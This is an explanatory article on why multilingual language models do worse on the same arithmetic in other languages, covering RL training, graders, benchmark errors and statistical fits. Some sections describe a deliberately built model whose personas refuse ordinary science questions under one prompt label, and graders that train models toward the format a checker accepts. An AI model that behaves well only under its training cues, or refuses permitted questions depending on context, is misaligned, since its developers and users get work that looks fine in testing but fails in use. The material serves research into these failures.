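# Spurious Training Cues and Capability Gaps Between Languages in Multilingual Models

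## What are spurious training cues and language-specific gaps?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers often train a model on a task using only one language, one way of posing the question and one answer format. A spurious cue is a feature that the training examples share but that isn't part of the task, such as their language or format. If its success comes to depend on such a cue, the model may do worse on the same task in another language or format. A capability gap is the difference in success on the same task when only the language or format changes.

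In an invented example, a developer trains a model on arithmetic word problems. The problems are all in English and come with the same instruction, and every accepted answer ends in `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around a number. One problem is "A school orders 48 chairs at 25 dollars each. What does the order cost?", and its accepted answer ends in `\boxed{1200}`. Later, a user in Denmark asks, "En skole bestiller 48 stole til 25 kroner stykket. Hvad koster ordren?" The multiplication is the same, but the question is in Danish, and the user doesn't mention a box and expects a sentence back.

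### How a model learns to solve such problems

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web. The November 2026 crawl by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds 2.2 billion pages. This text is divided very unevenly among languages. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) tested models on arithmetic problems in 15 languages, including Danish. For three groups of models whose training data is open to inspection, they put the English share of the pretraining text at 40% (Apertus), 50% (EuroLLM) and 90% (OLMo 2 and 3). A language's resource level is the amount of text available in it for training. Enevoldsen and colleagues approximate this by counting web pages, which they acknowledge is a rough proxy, partly because crawls of small languages contain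 more unusable and mislabelled text.

Because all of this text trains one network, a model can learn most of its arithmetic from English pages and still apply some of it in Danish.

Post-training follows pretraining and teaches the model tasks and behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies example answers and the model learns to imitate everything in them. If all the sample solutions to multiplication problems are in English and end with a boxed answer, the model learns to use English and box its answer as well as to multiply.

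Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) dispenses with sample solutions. The model writes its own answers, and a program checks each one and assigns a reward. In mathematics, as Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, explain in their survey of 58 studies, the program pulls the final answer out of the text and compares it with a reference answer. A common method for turning these rewards into learning is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, sampled 16 answers per question and gave answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, the score

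$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive score more likely and answers with a negative score less likely, with a limit on how much a single update can change the model. Suppose 4 of 16 answers to the chair problem get a reward of 1 and the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each rewarded answer scores about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all 16 get the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

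Now suppose one of the 12 unrewarded answers ends "The order costs 1200 dollars", with no box. A checker that looks only inside the box gives it no reward, so it receives the same −0.58 as an answer of 1,100. Training therefore pushes the model towards using the box as well as towards correct arithmetic. The model answers English prompts in English, so none of the 16 answers is in Danish. Training therefore neither rewards nor penalises Danish, and any change in the model's Danish is a side effect.

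The prompt template is the fixed wording and layout around each question. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without any SFT beforehand, using a template that describes a conversation between a user and an assistant. The assistant gives its reasoning first and then its answer, each inside its own pair of tags, and the template has one slot for the question. Mathematical answers had to appear in a specified form, such as in a box, so that a simple rule could check them. A separate reward for correct formatting had the same weight as the reward for a correct answer. DeepSeek kept the template minimal to avoid steering the content of the reasoning, but even a minimal template stays constant throughout training. The training environment consists of the prompts, graders and rules.

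A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The trace's language can differ from the language of the prompt, called the interface language. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single trace, which *DeepSeek-R1* attributes to the prominence of those two languages in pretraining.

In both training and testing, a program called an answer extractor finds the final answer in a model's text so that it can be graded. Different extractors look in different places. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example with a multiple-choice question about a runner's average speed. Before reinforcement learning, the model ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." Afterward, it ends with the letter B in a box. Both answers are right, but an extractor that searches only for boxes credits only the second. An improvement that comes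 from where the answer is written, rather than from better answers, is called a format gain.

### When a cue becomes a problem

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when two things occur together although neither causes the other. The cues here occur with the task, every time in the invented example, but they are spurious because multiplying 48 by 25 doesn't require English or a box.

That judgement depends on what the developer wants. If another program needs the box to read the answers, boxing them is part of the task. Enevoldsen and colleagues take this view in their own test. They ask for a box in every language and mark an answer wrong if their program cannot find one, because "reporting the answer as asked is part of the task". That seems fair when the prompt asks for a box, but it would be odd to apply the same standard to the Danish user, who didn't ask for one.

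A cue can also appear in every training example without doing harm, if the model applies what it learned whether or not the cue is present. Harm requires conditionalization, in which the model learns to show a behaviour only when some feature of the training context is present. The model then has a conditional policy, meaning that its behaviour depends on a feature of the prompt.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) deliberately built an extreme case. The experiment gave a small model, Gemma 3 1B, multiple-choice science questions prefixed with either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Supervised fine-tuning first trained the model to alternate between two personas. "Alice" answered under prefix A and refused under prefix B, while "Bob" did the reverse. Reinforcement learning then used only questions with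 prefix A. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under A, but fell from 0.40 to zero under B on the same questions. The same pattern appeared when the personas differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese, instead of in their names.

The researchers added those refusals themselves, so the experiment is little evidence of how often ordinary training produces anything similar. It does show that a model's performance can improve under one prompt and fall sharply under another, even when the questions are equally difficult.

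In 2020, when most of the examples came from image recognition, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues grouped a range of known failures under one name. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under changed conditions. One network recognised cows on grass but failed when they stood elsewhere. Another seemed to detect pneumonia on X-rays but had partly learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and how common pneumonia was there. BERT, an early language model, beat chance on a test of argument comprehension by looking for the word "not". Animals use shortcuts too. Rats that appeared to tell colours apart in a maze were smelling the paint. Researchers already had names for parts of the problem, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that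 seemed to do sums but was reacting to its questioner. The paper also explains why such failures escape notice. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network learned to use position instead of shape. New pictures with the same arrangement could not expose this, because position and shape gave the same answer. Accuracy dropped to guessing only when the objects moved. An English test with boxed answers likewise cannot show which rule the arithmetic model has learned, and the training examples cannot settle which rule the developer intended.

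### What can go wrong with the Danish question

The model may misread the question. *Stykket* means "apiece", and a model that takes 25 kroner as the price of the whole order will answer 25. It may understand the question but reason worse than it does in English and make a mistake in the multiplication. It may reach the right number but write it in words, as *tolv hundrede kroner*, which a program looking for digits will miss. Or it may correctly write "Det bliver 1.200 kroner", using the Danish dot to separate thousands, and be marked wrong because the grading program reads the dot as a decimal point and records 1.2.

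To find out which of these happens, researchers need matched items, which are versions of one problem that differ only in language or format. Enevoldsen and colleagues prepared 100 problem patterns in each of their 15 languages and generated 20 variants of each pattern with different names and numbers. They matched the reasoning steps and operations but not the exact wording, so the currency could change from dollars to kroner. They then searched each response for the numbers given in the problem, the correct intermediate results and the final answer. Models did worse on all three in languages with less text, and the gap widened from the first to the last. Models also varied in how often they put their answer in the requested box, from 94.5% of the time in German to 77.1% in Marathi.

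### Three sources of a gap

The obvious explanation for a language-specific gap is too little training text in that language. A model trained on little Danish may not have learned the word *stykket*, or its reasoning may become incoherent halfway through a Danish solution. The natural remedy would be more or better Danish text.

Dependence on a cue is a different problem, because the model may have all the Danish and arithmetic it needs. It just doesn't combine them unless the prompt resembles the ones it trained on. A telling sign would be a model that solves the Danish problem once the training template is restored, or fails on an English problem once the template is removed.

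A shortage of training text cannot explain every gap. Apertus-70B solved 22.7% of the problems in English and 58.5% on average in the other 14 languages, although English makes up about 40% of its pretraining text. Enevoldsen and colleagues count this among the quirks that their statistical model fails to predict. The cause is more likely to be how Apertus-70B responds to the English prompt or how the program grades those responses, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

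The remaining explanation is measurement error, where the model does equally well in both languages but its test scores differ. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this error can be. On MGSM, a widely used set of 250 school arithmetic problems in 11 languages, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. One cause was the answer extractor, which deleted commas and treated every dot as a decimal point, the same mistake that turns 1.200 kroner into 1.2. A better extractor raised the French score to 90.0%. Another cause was mistranslation. For example, a German question about how many girls are *not* in the girl scouts had lost its "not". After the questions were also corrected, GPT-5 scored 98.4% in French and 99.6% in English, which reduced the gap from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions. Weaker models still had a real gap after these corrections.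 Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored 97.2% in English and 85.2% in Swahili. And because the strongest models now solve nearly every problem in MGSM, the test could not reveal a gap that appears only on harder problems.

The same grading faults can create spurious cues when they occur during training. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 answers that checkers had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. The most common reasons for rejection were differences in language, formatting or notation. In a test, such an error lowers the model's score, but under GRPO it gives a correct answer a negative score whenever other answers in the group earn a reward. This trains the model towards whatever form the checker accepts.

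A gap can come from all three sources at once. Suppose the arithmetic model solves 90 of 100 problems in English and 60 in Danish. A manual check of the Danish failures finds 10 correct answers that the extractor misread, and restoring the training template recovers another 12. The remaining 8 problems in the gap may be due to too little Danish text, or to another cue that nobody has tested.

The sources of a real gap can be hard to separate because one can hide another. In tests by Peter and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B scored 45.2% on the Bengali problems, largely because it often wrote its answers in Bengali digits, which the extractor could not read. Correcting the questions while keeping that extractor lowered the score slightly, to 44.0%, so anyone who stopped there would have concluded that the translations were fine. With an extractor that handled the digits, the same corrections raised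 the score from 86.4% to 91.2%.

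## How large are the gaps between languages, and what predicts them?

The gap between English and other languages on the same school arithmetic problems can be 3 points or nearly 50, depending on the model. The scores below come from Multilingual GSM-Symbolic, which Enevoldsen and colleagues used to test open models on matched problems in 15 languages. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

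| Model | English | Average of the other 14 | Gap | Weakest language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning on | 98.0% | 94.7% | 3.3 | Marathi, 90.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.5% | 90.7% | 5.8 | Marathi, 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.1% | 72.3% | 19.8 | Marathi, 31.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 91.8% | 49.0% | 42.8 | Marathi, 10.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 70.5% | 22.9% | 47.6 | Icelandic, 1.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 55.6% | 17.0% | 38.6 | Marathi, 0.3% |

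A model's English score is a poor predictor of its scores in other languages. Qwen3.5-27B and Olmo 3 7B Instruct are 6 points apart in English but 46 points apart in the other languages.

### How the test was built

Changing the names and numbers in 100 problem templates yields 30,000 questions across 15 languages, including Icelandic, which has fewer than 400,000 native speakers, and Marathi, which tens of millions of people speak. The changes matter because the original English problems have been online for years, and a model may have memorised them. Across models and languages, accuracy was 3.1 points lower on the new variants than on the original questions. The drop ranged from 1.7 points in English to 5.5 in Russian, but neither a language's resource level nor its distance from English predicted it.

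Native speakers translated the templates, starting from drafts by language models that were not among those tested. They also switched each problem to local currencies, units, cultural references and numerals. Enevoldsen and colleagues then had a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer 20 versions of every problem, and they reviewed by hand each template on which it made a mistake to check whether the question was at fault. One problem asked how much more likely a die is to show more than 3 than to show two even numbers in a row. The answer could be a ratio or a difference of 25 percentage points, so they added a phrase asking for percentage points.

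Localisation could also affect scores, since English problems in feet and pounds might be harder or easier than Danish ones in metres and kilos. But converting the English set to metric units left the models' average scores within one point of the originals, so units don't explain the gaps. Human checking of the translations mattered more. In Icelandic, the only language in which Enevoldsen and colleagues tested this, average scores on unchecked machine translations and on verified ones differed by more than one point.

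Even with 100 templates, one model's score in one language has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Halving that error would take about 400 templates, because more variants of the same problems add very little information. A difference of two or three points between one model's scores in two languages is therefore weak evidence of a real gap.

### Separating the influences

A raw gap mixes several influences. Larger models do better everywhere, some problems are harder than others, and languages with little text may also be the ones least like English. To estimate these influences together, Enevoldsen and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects logistic model to 46 model configurations from nine families, with about 1.4 million answers in all. If $p$ is the probability that a particular model solves a particular problem in a particular language, the equation has this form:

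$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{size} + \beta_2\,\text{resource level} + \beta_3\,\text{reasoning} + \beta_4\,\text{distance} + \dots + u$$

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 at a 50% chance and rises without limit as $p$ approaches 100%. Using log-odds keeps predictions between 0% and 100%, and it makes the same coefficient move a score much more in the middle of the scale than near the top. For example, adding 0.77 raises a 50% chance to 68% but a 90% chance only to 95%.

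The $\beta$ terms are fixed effects, or the average influence of each feature. Size (in parameters) and resource level (in web pages) are on a logarithmic scale. Reasoning indicates whether the model's reasoning mode was on, although every model was prompted to work step by step. Distance measures how much a language's grammar differs from that of English, using 103 features such as word order and case marking. The dots stand for a measure of tokenization and interaction terms, which let the effect of one feature depend on another.

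The last term, $u$, is a sum of random effects, which are adjustments for differences that the features miss:

- The family adjustment covers whatever related models share, such as training data and post-training. It also keeps a family with many sizes from counting as many independent pieces of evidence.
- The base-model adjustment allows a model to be better or worse than its size suggests.
- The variant adjustment distinguishes runs of the same model with reasoning on and off.
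- The problem adjustment allows some templates to be harder for everyone.
- The language adjustment allows a language to be harder or easier for all models than its features predict.
- The model-by-language adjustment allows one model to do unusually well or badly in one language.

The fitted main effects are on a common scale. Each step is one standard deviation of the feature, except for reasoning, which is either off or on. The final column shows how one step changes an otherwise average model's chance of solving a problem, starting from 50%.

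| Feature | One step | Change in log-odds | New chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 3.6 times as many parameters | +1.77 | 85% |
| Resource level | 7.3 times as many web pages | +0.77 | 68% |
| Reasoning | switched on | +0.67 | 66% |
| Distance from English | one standard deviation further | −0.25 | 44% |

Enevoldsen and colleagues give the size effect as 1.77 in their abstract but 1.88 in their list of findings. The full table of estimates also gives 1.77, while 1.88 matches a separate fit that excludes reasoning, so 1.77 is the right figure to compare with the other estimates.

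### What a weaker language costs in model size

Model size and a language's resource level both affect the log-odds, so a gap in resources can be expressed as a difference in model size. In an example from Enevoldsen and colleagues, a 32B model working in Marathi performs like a model about a third the size (10B) working in English.

The individual scores suggest a larger gap than the 10B figure does. Gemma 3 27B solved 86.7% of the problems in Marathi, about the same as the 87.1% that Gemma 3 4B solved in English. Qwen2.5-32B solved 72.0% in Marathi, well below the 81.5% that Qwen2.5-3B solved in English. The 10B figure helps illustrate how a change of language compares with a change in model size, but using it to predict the gap for any particular model would be risky.

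Enevoldsen and colleagues also estimate that doubling a model's size helps about as much as having 15 times as much web text in a language, or about four doublings. Those numbers again seem to come from the fit without reasoning. The coefficients of the full fit give about 11 times as much text, or three and a half doublings. Both estimates come from comparing existing languages. Nobody in this study added, say, Marathi text to a model's training and measured the effect. A language with more web pages may also have better-edited text or more mathematics in it, and the coefficient would include the benefit of that too.

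### Resource level, distance and tokenization

Of a language's features, resource level is the strongest predictor of the size of the gap. According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026, English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses. Languages of poorer countries have few web pages even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

A shortage of text hurts small models most. In the full fit, with reasoning off, a language with 7.3 times as many web pages as another scores 1.17 log-odds higher on a 1B model but only 0.46 higher on a 32B model. If the language with fewer pages scores 50% on both models, the other scores 76% on the 1B model and 61% on the 32B model. Part of this pattern is an artefact, because strong models have no room left to improve in English but can still improve in Icelandic. When Enevoldsen and colleagues kept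 only models that scored below 90% in English, the interaction between size and resource level shrank by about 30%.

Reasoning narrows the resource gap as well. With reasoning on, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 83.1% to 90.3% in English and from 55.6% to 74.4% in the other languages, which cut its gap from 27.5 points to 16.0.

Distance from English has a smaller effect, but the effect does not shrink as models get larger. Reasoning seemed to help slightly with distant languages, though this result did not hold in other versions of the fit.

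The effect of distance is also hard to separate from the effect of tokenization. Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces, or tokens, and it usually cuts languages unlike English into more of them. The average number of tokens per word, called fertility, has a correlation of 0.8 with distance, which is too strong for a fit on 15 languages to separate the two reliably. Enevoldsen and colleagues therefore tested only whether a model that cuts a language into more pieces than other models do also performs worse in it. The estimated effect was −0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is some evidence that a particular model's tokenizer isn't to blame, but it can't rule out a disadvantage that all tokenizers share, because that would show up as part of the distance effect. Adding a language's script to the fit made almost no difference.

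### What the predictors leave unexplained

Enevoldsen and colleagues compared the full fit with one that left out the language features. The features explained 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation specific to individual model-language pairs.

The variation between languages reflects how hard each language is for models in general. Marathi is hard for nearly all of them, mostly because it has few web pages and is distant from English. The model-specific variation reflects which languages are unusually hard or easy for a particular model, and the features explain much less of it. With reasoning off, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B score almost the same in English, at 92.8% and 93.7%. In Marathi, Qwen3.5-4B scores 35.7%, while Qwen3-4B scores at least 56.7%, which is its score in Icelandic, its weakest language. The number of Marathi web pages is the same for both models,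 so it can't explain this difference by itself.

The leftover variation is large enough to matter. For a model with a 50% chance on a problem, a typical model-by-language adjustment would move the chance to 64% or 36%, while the typical leftover adjustment for a language as a whole would move it only to 56% or 44%. The percentages explained depend slightly on how the statistical model is set up, but the contrast between them is the same in every version. A robustness check gives 89% and 20%, or 91% and 16% after allowing individual problems to be harder in some languages than in others.

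The unexplained 77% includes every difference in how developers built their models beyond size, reasoning and relative fertility, starting with the choice of pretraining text, so it should not be read as the share due to spurious cues. Page count and distance are the same for every model, so they can explain model-specific differences only by interacting with a model's size or reasoning. Relative fertility varies by model but had almost no effect. In the families with open training data, the average English advantage is −21 points for Apertus (40% English text), 7 for EuroLLM (50%), 42 for OLMo 2 and 25 for OLMo 3 (both 90%). The EuroLLM figure would be 10 without a 1.7B model that solved almost nothing in any language. The averages are in roughly the order one would expect if the language mix of the training text were responsible, although the families differ in many other ways.

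Post-training may also affect the gap. The Instruct and Think versions of Olmo 3 7B share their pretraining but not their post-training, and Think scores 3.7 points higher than Instruct in English and 23 points higher in the other languages. But Think also writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, which may be what helps it in weaker languages. The scores cannot separate the effect of this reasoning from that of anything the model learned to associate with English prompts.

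The same imbalance limits how accurately anyone can predict a language's scores without testing. When Enevoldsen and colleagues left one language out and predicted its scores from the other 14, they were off by 3.2 points on average for the language as a whole and by 6.0 points for a specific model. The largest misses included the unusually low English score of Apertus-70B, which the fit had predicted to be 75%, and the scores of several large models in Estonian. Testing 10 templates in the missing language cut the error for a specific model from 6.0 to 4.2 points. Testing only one raised it to 8.4 points, because a single problem may happen to be easy or hard.

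### Missing boxes

Some of the measured gap may be unrelated to arithmetic, because an answer without the requested box counts as wrong. Models left out the box more often in Marathi than in German, and this could account for up to 17 points of the average difference between the two languages. The actual contribution is probably smaller, because a small model whose Marathi output becomes incoherent may well produce neither a box nor a correct answer.

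The same rule complicates the finding that gaps widen over the course of a solution. In the fit without reasoning, the effect of resource level is 0.30 for picking up the numbers in the problem, 0.42 for intermediate results and 0.71 for the final answer. Enevoldsen and colleagues take this to mean that performance degrades at every stage, which is plausible because one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. However, the grading program looked for the earlier numbers anywhere in the response but required the final answer in a box, so part of the larger effect on the final answer may come from failures to follow the format.

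### Leading models in 2026

None of these results covers the strongest models available. The fit includes only open models of up to 72 billion parameters. The published figures for more capable systems are mostly averages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, has results on two multilingual tests. Global MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. MILU tests knowledge, much of it specific to Indian culture, in ten Indian languages and English.

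| Model | Global MMLU, 42 languages | MILU, 11 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89.0% | 89.3% |

These high scores make it unlikely that Fable 5.1 fails badly in a large share of the 42 languages, but it could still be weak in a few. A model with 95% in 40 languages and 74% in the other two would also average 94.0%. Anthropic notes that Claude's "output quality varies by language". Picking an option in Yoruba is also easier than writing a good answer in it, and Enevoldsen and colleagues avoided Global MMLU partly because multiple-choice questions allow shortcuts.

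Scores for individual languages, where available, show gaps even on school arithmetic. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B solves 97.5% of the problems in English and 89.5% in Icelandic. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct solves 96.4% in English but only 19.3% in Estonian. Beyond mathematics, Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, describe large remaining gaps in capabilities and safety for many languages outside a small dominant group.

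Older results show how much models have improved, and also how a very low score can mislead. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o reports how several models scored on multiple-choice school science questions translated into African languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3% in English, 27.3% in Yoruba and 6.1% in Amharic, while the newer GPT-4o mini scored 42.7% in Amharic. Each question had four options, so a model that knew no Amharic and guessed at random should have scored about 25%. Many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's Amharic replies therefore probably contained no choice that the grader could count.

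## Why can training fail to separate a task from its cues?

Scarce text explains part of the gap between languages, but training can also create a gap between two languages when the model has seen plenty of text in both. A training reward depends only on how the model answers the training prompts. If those prompts are all in English and ask for a boxed answer, a model that would fail in Danish can get the same reward as one that would succeed.

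### Equal rewards, different behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible answer to each prompt, so a language model is a policy. Suppose one policy solves the chair problem in any language, while another solves it in English but misreads *stykket* in Danish. Both earn a reward of 1 on the English version and on every other English problem, so more English problems would not separate them. Statisticians call it a failure of identification when several explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind doesn't help.

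*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training setting. Developers often treat these models as interchangeable, but the models can behave very differently in use.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, prove a version of this for prompt templates. Their models answer questions about images, but the proof doesn't depend on the images. Suppose every training template asks for a box, and a new template asks for the answer between a pair of tags instead. Take two policies that always get the answer right and behave identically on every template except the new one. There, the flexible policy uses the tags and the rigid policy still uses a box. The grader gives the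 highest reward, $R_{\max}$, to a correct answer in the requested format and the lowest, $R_{\min}$, to an answer in any other format. Both policies then earn the highest possible training reward. But if a share $m$ of the test prompts uses the new template, their test rewards differ by at least

$$m\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min})$$

If rewards are 1 or 0 and a fifth of the test prompts use the new template, the flexible policy scores 100% and the rigid one 80%, a gap of 0.2. If only 2% of the prompts use it, the gap is 0.02. The gap depends on how often users depart from the training format, not on how many other formats exist.

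The rigid policy in this proof makes no arithmetic mistakes, so its whole loss comes from where it writes the answer. Tang and colleagues also prove a broader result that covers wrong answers. When the training prompts are a vanishingly small part of what users might ask, infinitely many rules agree with the correct one on every training prompt but differ from it on some other prompts. The size of the loss depends on how badly a rule does on those other prompts. For example, if two policies do equally well on English questions, but one solves 90% of the Danish questions and the other solves 60%, their overall scores differ by 7.5 percentage points when a quarter of the test is in Danish.

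Giving partial credit, such as for good intermediate steps, would not help training separate a task from its cues as long as the grader scores only answers to the training prompts.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't show training must end with the rigid policy, since the flexible policy also earns the top training reward. Which policy training produces depends on factors other than the reward, such as what the model learned in pretraining and how the training algorithm searches. For example, a search that tends towards simple rules will favour a cue-dependent rule whenever that rule is simpler than the intended one.

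Some evidence suggests the problem can be mild when training data comes from several sources. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark that tests models on data from unfamiliar sources, provides several training sources for each task. The standard deviation of scores averaged 2.6 points on unfamiliar data and 2.0 points on familiar data, excluding two datasets that measure performance on small subgroups. So models that looked equally good in training also did about equally well elsewhere, perhaps because their training data was varied. However, a small spread can't rule out a shortcut that all the models share.

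### How a pass-or-fail grader merges format with correctness

The usual grader adds a difficulty of its own. In effect, it makes two checks, whether the answer is in the required format and whether it is correct, and multiplies the results:

$$V = V_f \cdot V_c$$

Each factor is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so an answer earns a reward only if it passes both checks. As with the chair problem, a correct answer without a box scores no better than a wrong one.

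GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so it is useful to know how much of that difference reflects correctness. Tang and colleagues derive this share. Let $p_f$ be the probability that an answer has the right format and $p_c$ the probability that it is correct, and suppose for now that the two are independent. The reward is then 1 with probability $p_f p_c$. The variance of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability of a 1 times the probability of a 0, so the total variance of the reward is

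$$\text{Var}(V) = p_f p_c\,(1-p_f p_c)$$

Among answers in the right format, only correctness can change the reward, and the variance is $p_c(1-p_c)$. Among all other answers, the reward is always 0 and has no variance. Since a fraction $p_f$ of answers has the right format, correctness contributes $p_f p_c(1-p_c)$ to the total. The rest comes from the difference in average reward between answers with the right format and answers without it. When the contribution of correctness is divided by the total, the factor $p_f p_c$ cancels, which leaves

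$$\text{share due to correctness} = \frac{1-p_c}{1-p_f p_c}$$

If a model gets 60% of its answers right and boxes half of all its answers, correctness accounts for 0.4/0.7, or 57%, of the variance, and the box accounts for the remaining 43%. If the model boxes 95% of its answers, correctness accounts for 0.4/0.43, or 93%. Format therefore matters most early in training, before the model has learned to use the box reliably.

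The formula also implies that the better a model already is at the task, the more its training is about format. For a model that already gets 90% of its answers right but boxes only half of them, the share is 0.1/0.55, or 18%. In the question about the runner's speed that Lyu describes, for example, the model had the right answer before reinforcement learning, which added only the box.

Format and correctness are probably not fully independent. A model that loses track of a long calculation may both get the answer wrong and omit the box. The formula should then use the success rate among boxed answers in place of $p_c$. Suppose the model still boxes half its answers and gets 60% right overall, but gets 80% of the boxed ones right and 40% of the others. The share falls from 57% to 0.2/0.6, or 33%. It would rise if boxed answers were correct less often than the others.

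This share is only a rough guide to what a model learns, because an update also depends on how the model's parameters affect its answers. Still, it is a reason to score format and correctness separately, as Tang and colleagues do in their training method. But a better grader would not solve the identification problem. Even when a model boxes every answer, so that all the variance in its reward reflects correctness, that variance still comes entirely from English prompts.

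### Training as a choice among policies

The tie between policies leaves open how training moves from one to another. Barzdukas and colleagues offer a simple mathematical account. They treat a model as a mixture of conditional policies, as if it picked one of several characters at random before each answer and then answered as that character would:

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=w_1\,\pi_1(y\mid x)+w_2\,\pi_2(y\mid x)+\dots+w_N\,\pi_N(y\mid x)$$

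Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $\pi_i(y\mid x)$ is the probability that policy $i$ gives that answer. The weight $w_i$ is the chance of picking policy $i$. It depends on an adjustable number $\eta_i$:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\eta_i}}{e^{\eta_1}+e^{\eta_2}+\dots+e^{\eta_N}}$$

This formula ensures that the weights are positive and add up to 1. In this idealised version, training changes only the weights, not the policies.

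Let $r_i$ be the average reward that policy $i$ earns on the training prompts, and let $\bar R$ be the average for the whole mixture. Following the gradient, the direction in which the average reward rises fastest, changes each $\eta_i$ at the rate

$$w_i\,(r_i-\bar R)$$

A policy gains weight if its reward is higher than the mixture's average and loses weight if it is lower. The formula doesn't include what the policy would do on any other prompt.

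Suppose Alice answers 60% of questions correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the opposite. Both start with a weight of 0.5 and $\eta=0$, and training uses only label A. Alice earns 0.6 and Bob earns 0, so the average is 0.3. With a step size of 1, Alice's $\eta$ changes by 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.15 and Bob's by 0.5 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.15. After this first step, Alice's weight is $e^{0.15}/(e^{0.15}+e^{-0.15})$, or 0.57. Repeating the calculation gives the following scores.

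| Steps | Alice's weight | Score under A | Score under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 34% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 39% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 54% | 6% |
| In the limit | 1.00 | 60% | 0% |

Every gain under A comes with an equal loss under B, although neither Alice nor Bob has become better or worse at answering questions.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove two general results about this process, assuming that training proceeds in infinitely small steps and that the policies don't all earn the same reward. The first, concentration, is that the weight of every policy earning less than the best one shrinks towards zero. The second, amplification, is that if several policies tie for the best reward, any lead one of them has at the start keeps growing.

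Amplification matters most for spurious cues, because a cue-dependent policy and a general one can tie in training. In a hypothetical example, an English-only policy starts with a weight of 50%, a general policy with 20% and a poor policy with 30%. The first two each solve 60% of the English problems, and the poor one solves none. Only the general policy can solve Danish problems, and it solves 60% of those too. Under the update rule, the sum of all the $\eta$ values stays constant, and so does the difference in $e^{-\eta}$ between the two tied policies. It follows that when the poor policy's weight has fallen to 1%, the English-only policy has 90% and the general policy has 9%. The English score has risen from 42% to 59%, but the Danish score has fallen from 12% to 5%, even though the general policy was available from the start and tied for the highest reward.

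That fall depends on the algorithm. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, leaves the ratio between tied policies unchanged. In the invented case, the weights would then be about 71%, 28% and 1%, and the Danish score would rise from 12% to 17%. So the same English training could help or harm Danish, and the English scores would look the same either way.

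### The Alice and Bob experiments

To test whether a real language model behaves this way, Barzdukas and colleagues had to build one that resembled a mixture. They took 375 multiple-choice questions from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and wrote four sample responses to each, one for every combination of persona and label. Each response began with the persona's name and ended with a letter in square brackets, or with a zero for a refusal. After supervised fine-tuning on these 1,500 examples, Gemma 3 1B used each name about half the time. When the researchers began a response with "I am Alice", the model answered under label A and refused under label B, and it did the reverse when they used Bob's name.

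They then trained the model with GRPO on 480 questions, all with label A, and rewarded only correct answers. The reward did not depend on the name, but the model came to call itself Alice almost every time. This switch caused accuracy to rise from 0.40 to 0.63 under A and fall to zero under B. Training on label B instead led the model to call itself Bob and reduced accuracy under A to zero.

Before any of this training, Gemma 3 1B got 65.1% of the questions right. Fine-tuning then taught it to refuse about half the time, and reinforcement learning undid that for one label. The improvement to 0.63 therefore does not mean that the model learned any science, but a developer who looked only at label A would think the training had succeeded.

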